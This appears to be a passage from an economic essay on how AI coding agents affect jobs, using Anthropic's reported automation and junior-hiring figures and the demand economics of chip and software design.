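Anthropic is an extreme example, because it automates so much of its own coding. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, by Rai, summarises the company's filing for its stock market launch. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and the daily amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The number of employees grew more than fivefold from the end of 2024 to September 2026. In April 2026, the value of Anthropic's own use of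 Claude, at customer prices, passed its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock.

Anthropic's revenue grew 86-fold between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, so it needed far fewer people for each dollar it earned. The company attributes part of this to employees who use several agents on work that would once have required a larger team. Some of the displaced jobs would be ones the company never advertised. But revenue also depends on demand for Claude, which can grow without any change in how the staff work.

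The clearest change is in who gets hired. The Russian-language article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) gives staffing figures from the company's October study. Between January 2025 and June 2026, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of everyone in the technical departments. These shares don't show whether the number of junior jobs fell. Junior hires fell in number only if total technical hiring grew less than threefold, and junior technical staff did so only if their departments grew by less than 50%. Anthropic expanded so fast that it probably employed more junior technical staff at the end of the period than at the start.

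Anthropic still needs people partly because, according to the same article, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half of the working week in some teams. The company says it increasingly looks for people who can work independently and make decisions. However, Anthropic didn't introduce agents as an experiment, and it was growing and reorganising at the same time, so the study can't establish that AI caused the drop in junior hiring. He and colleagues found no clear difference between junior and senior developers in how much AI raised their output, which is some evidence against the idea that beginners gain less from the tools. Employers may still prefer experienced staff if the ability to judge the results is scarce.

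Anthropic's figures are a poor guide to employment among chip designers or machine learning engineers in general. A company whose sales are growing this fast would probably hire many more people with or without agents. A slower-growing firm that doubled each engineer's output might keep the same number of projects and let the team shrink.

Whether faster design tools reduce the total work for human designers depends on demand. Goldie and Mirhoseini hope that faster design will let teams make more chips, and that companies without chip designers will order chips of their own. Suppose that design work makes up 40% of the cost of a new chip, and that tools halve the hours it takes. The chip then costs 20% less. Designers would work as many hours in total as before only if this 20% price cut doubled the number of designs ordered. That would be a strong response, although shorter waiting times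 could attract some customers whom a lower price alone would not.

Demand for software may respond more strongly, because labour makes up a larger part of its cost and a company can release a new program without paying a factory. Demand can also grow on the hardware side. Meta plans four generations of accelerators in two years, and each needs its own kernels. But new demand helps engineers only if the additional projects need them. If a company without chip designers can get a chip from an almost fully automated service, the order creates work mainly for the people who run the service and verify its designs. New jobs are therefore most likely for engineers who can choose goals, build evaluators and check results, and least likely for those whose main task was the search.
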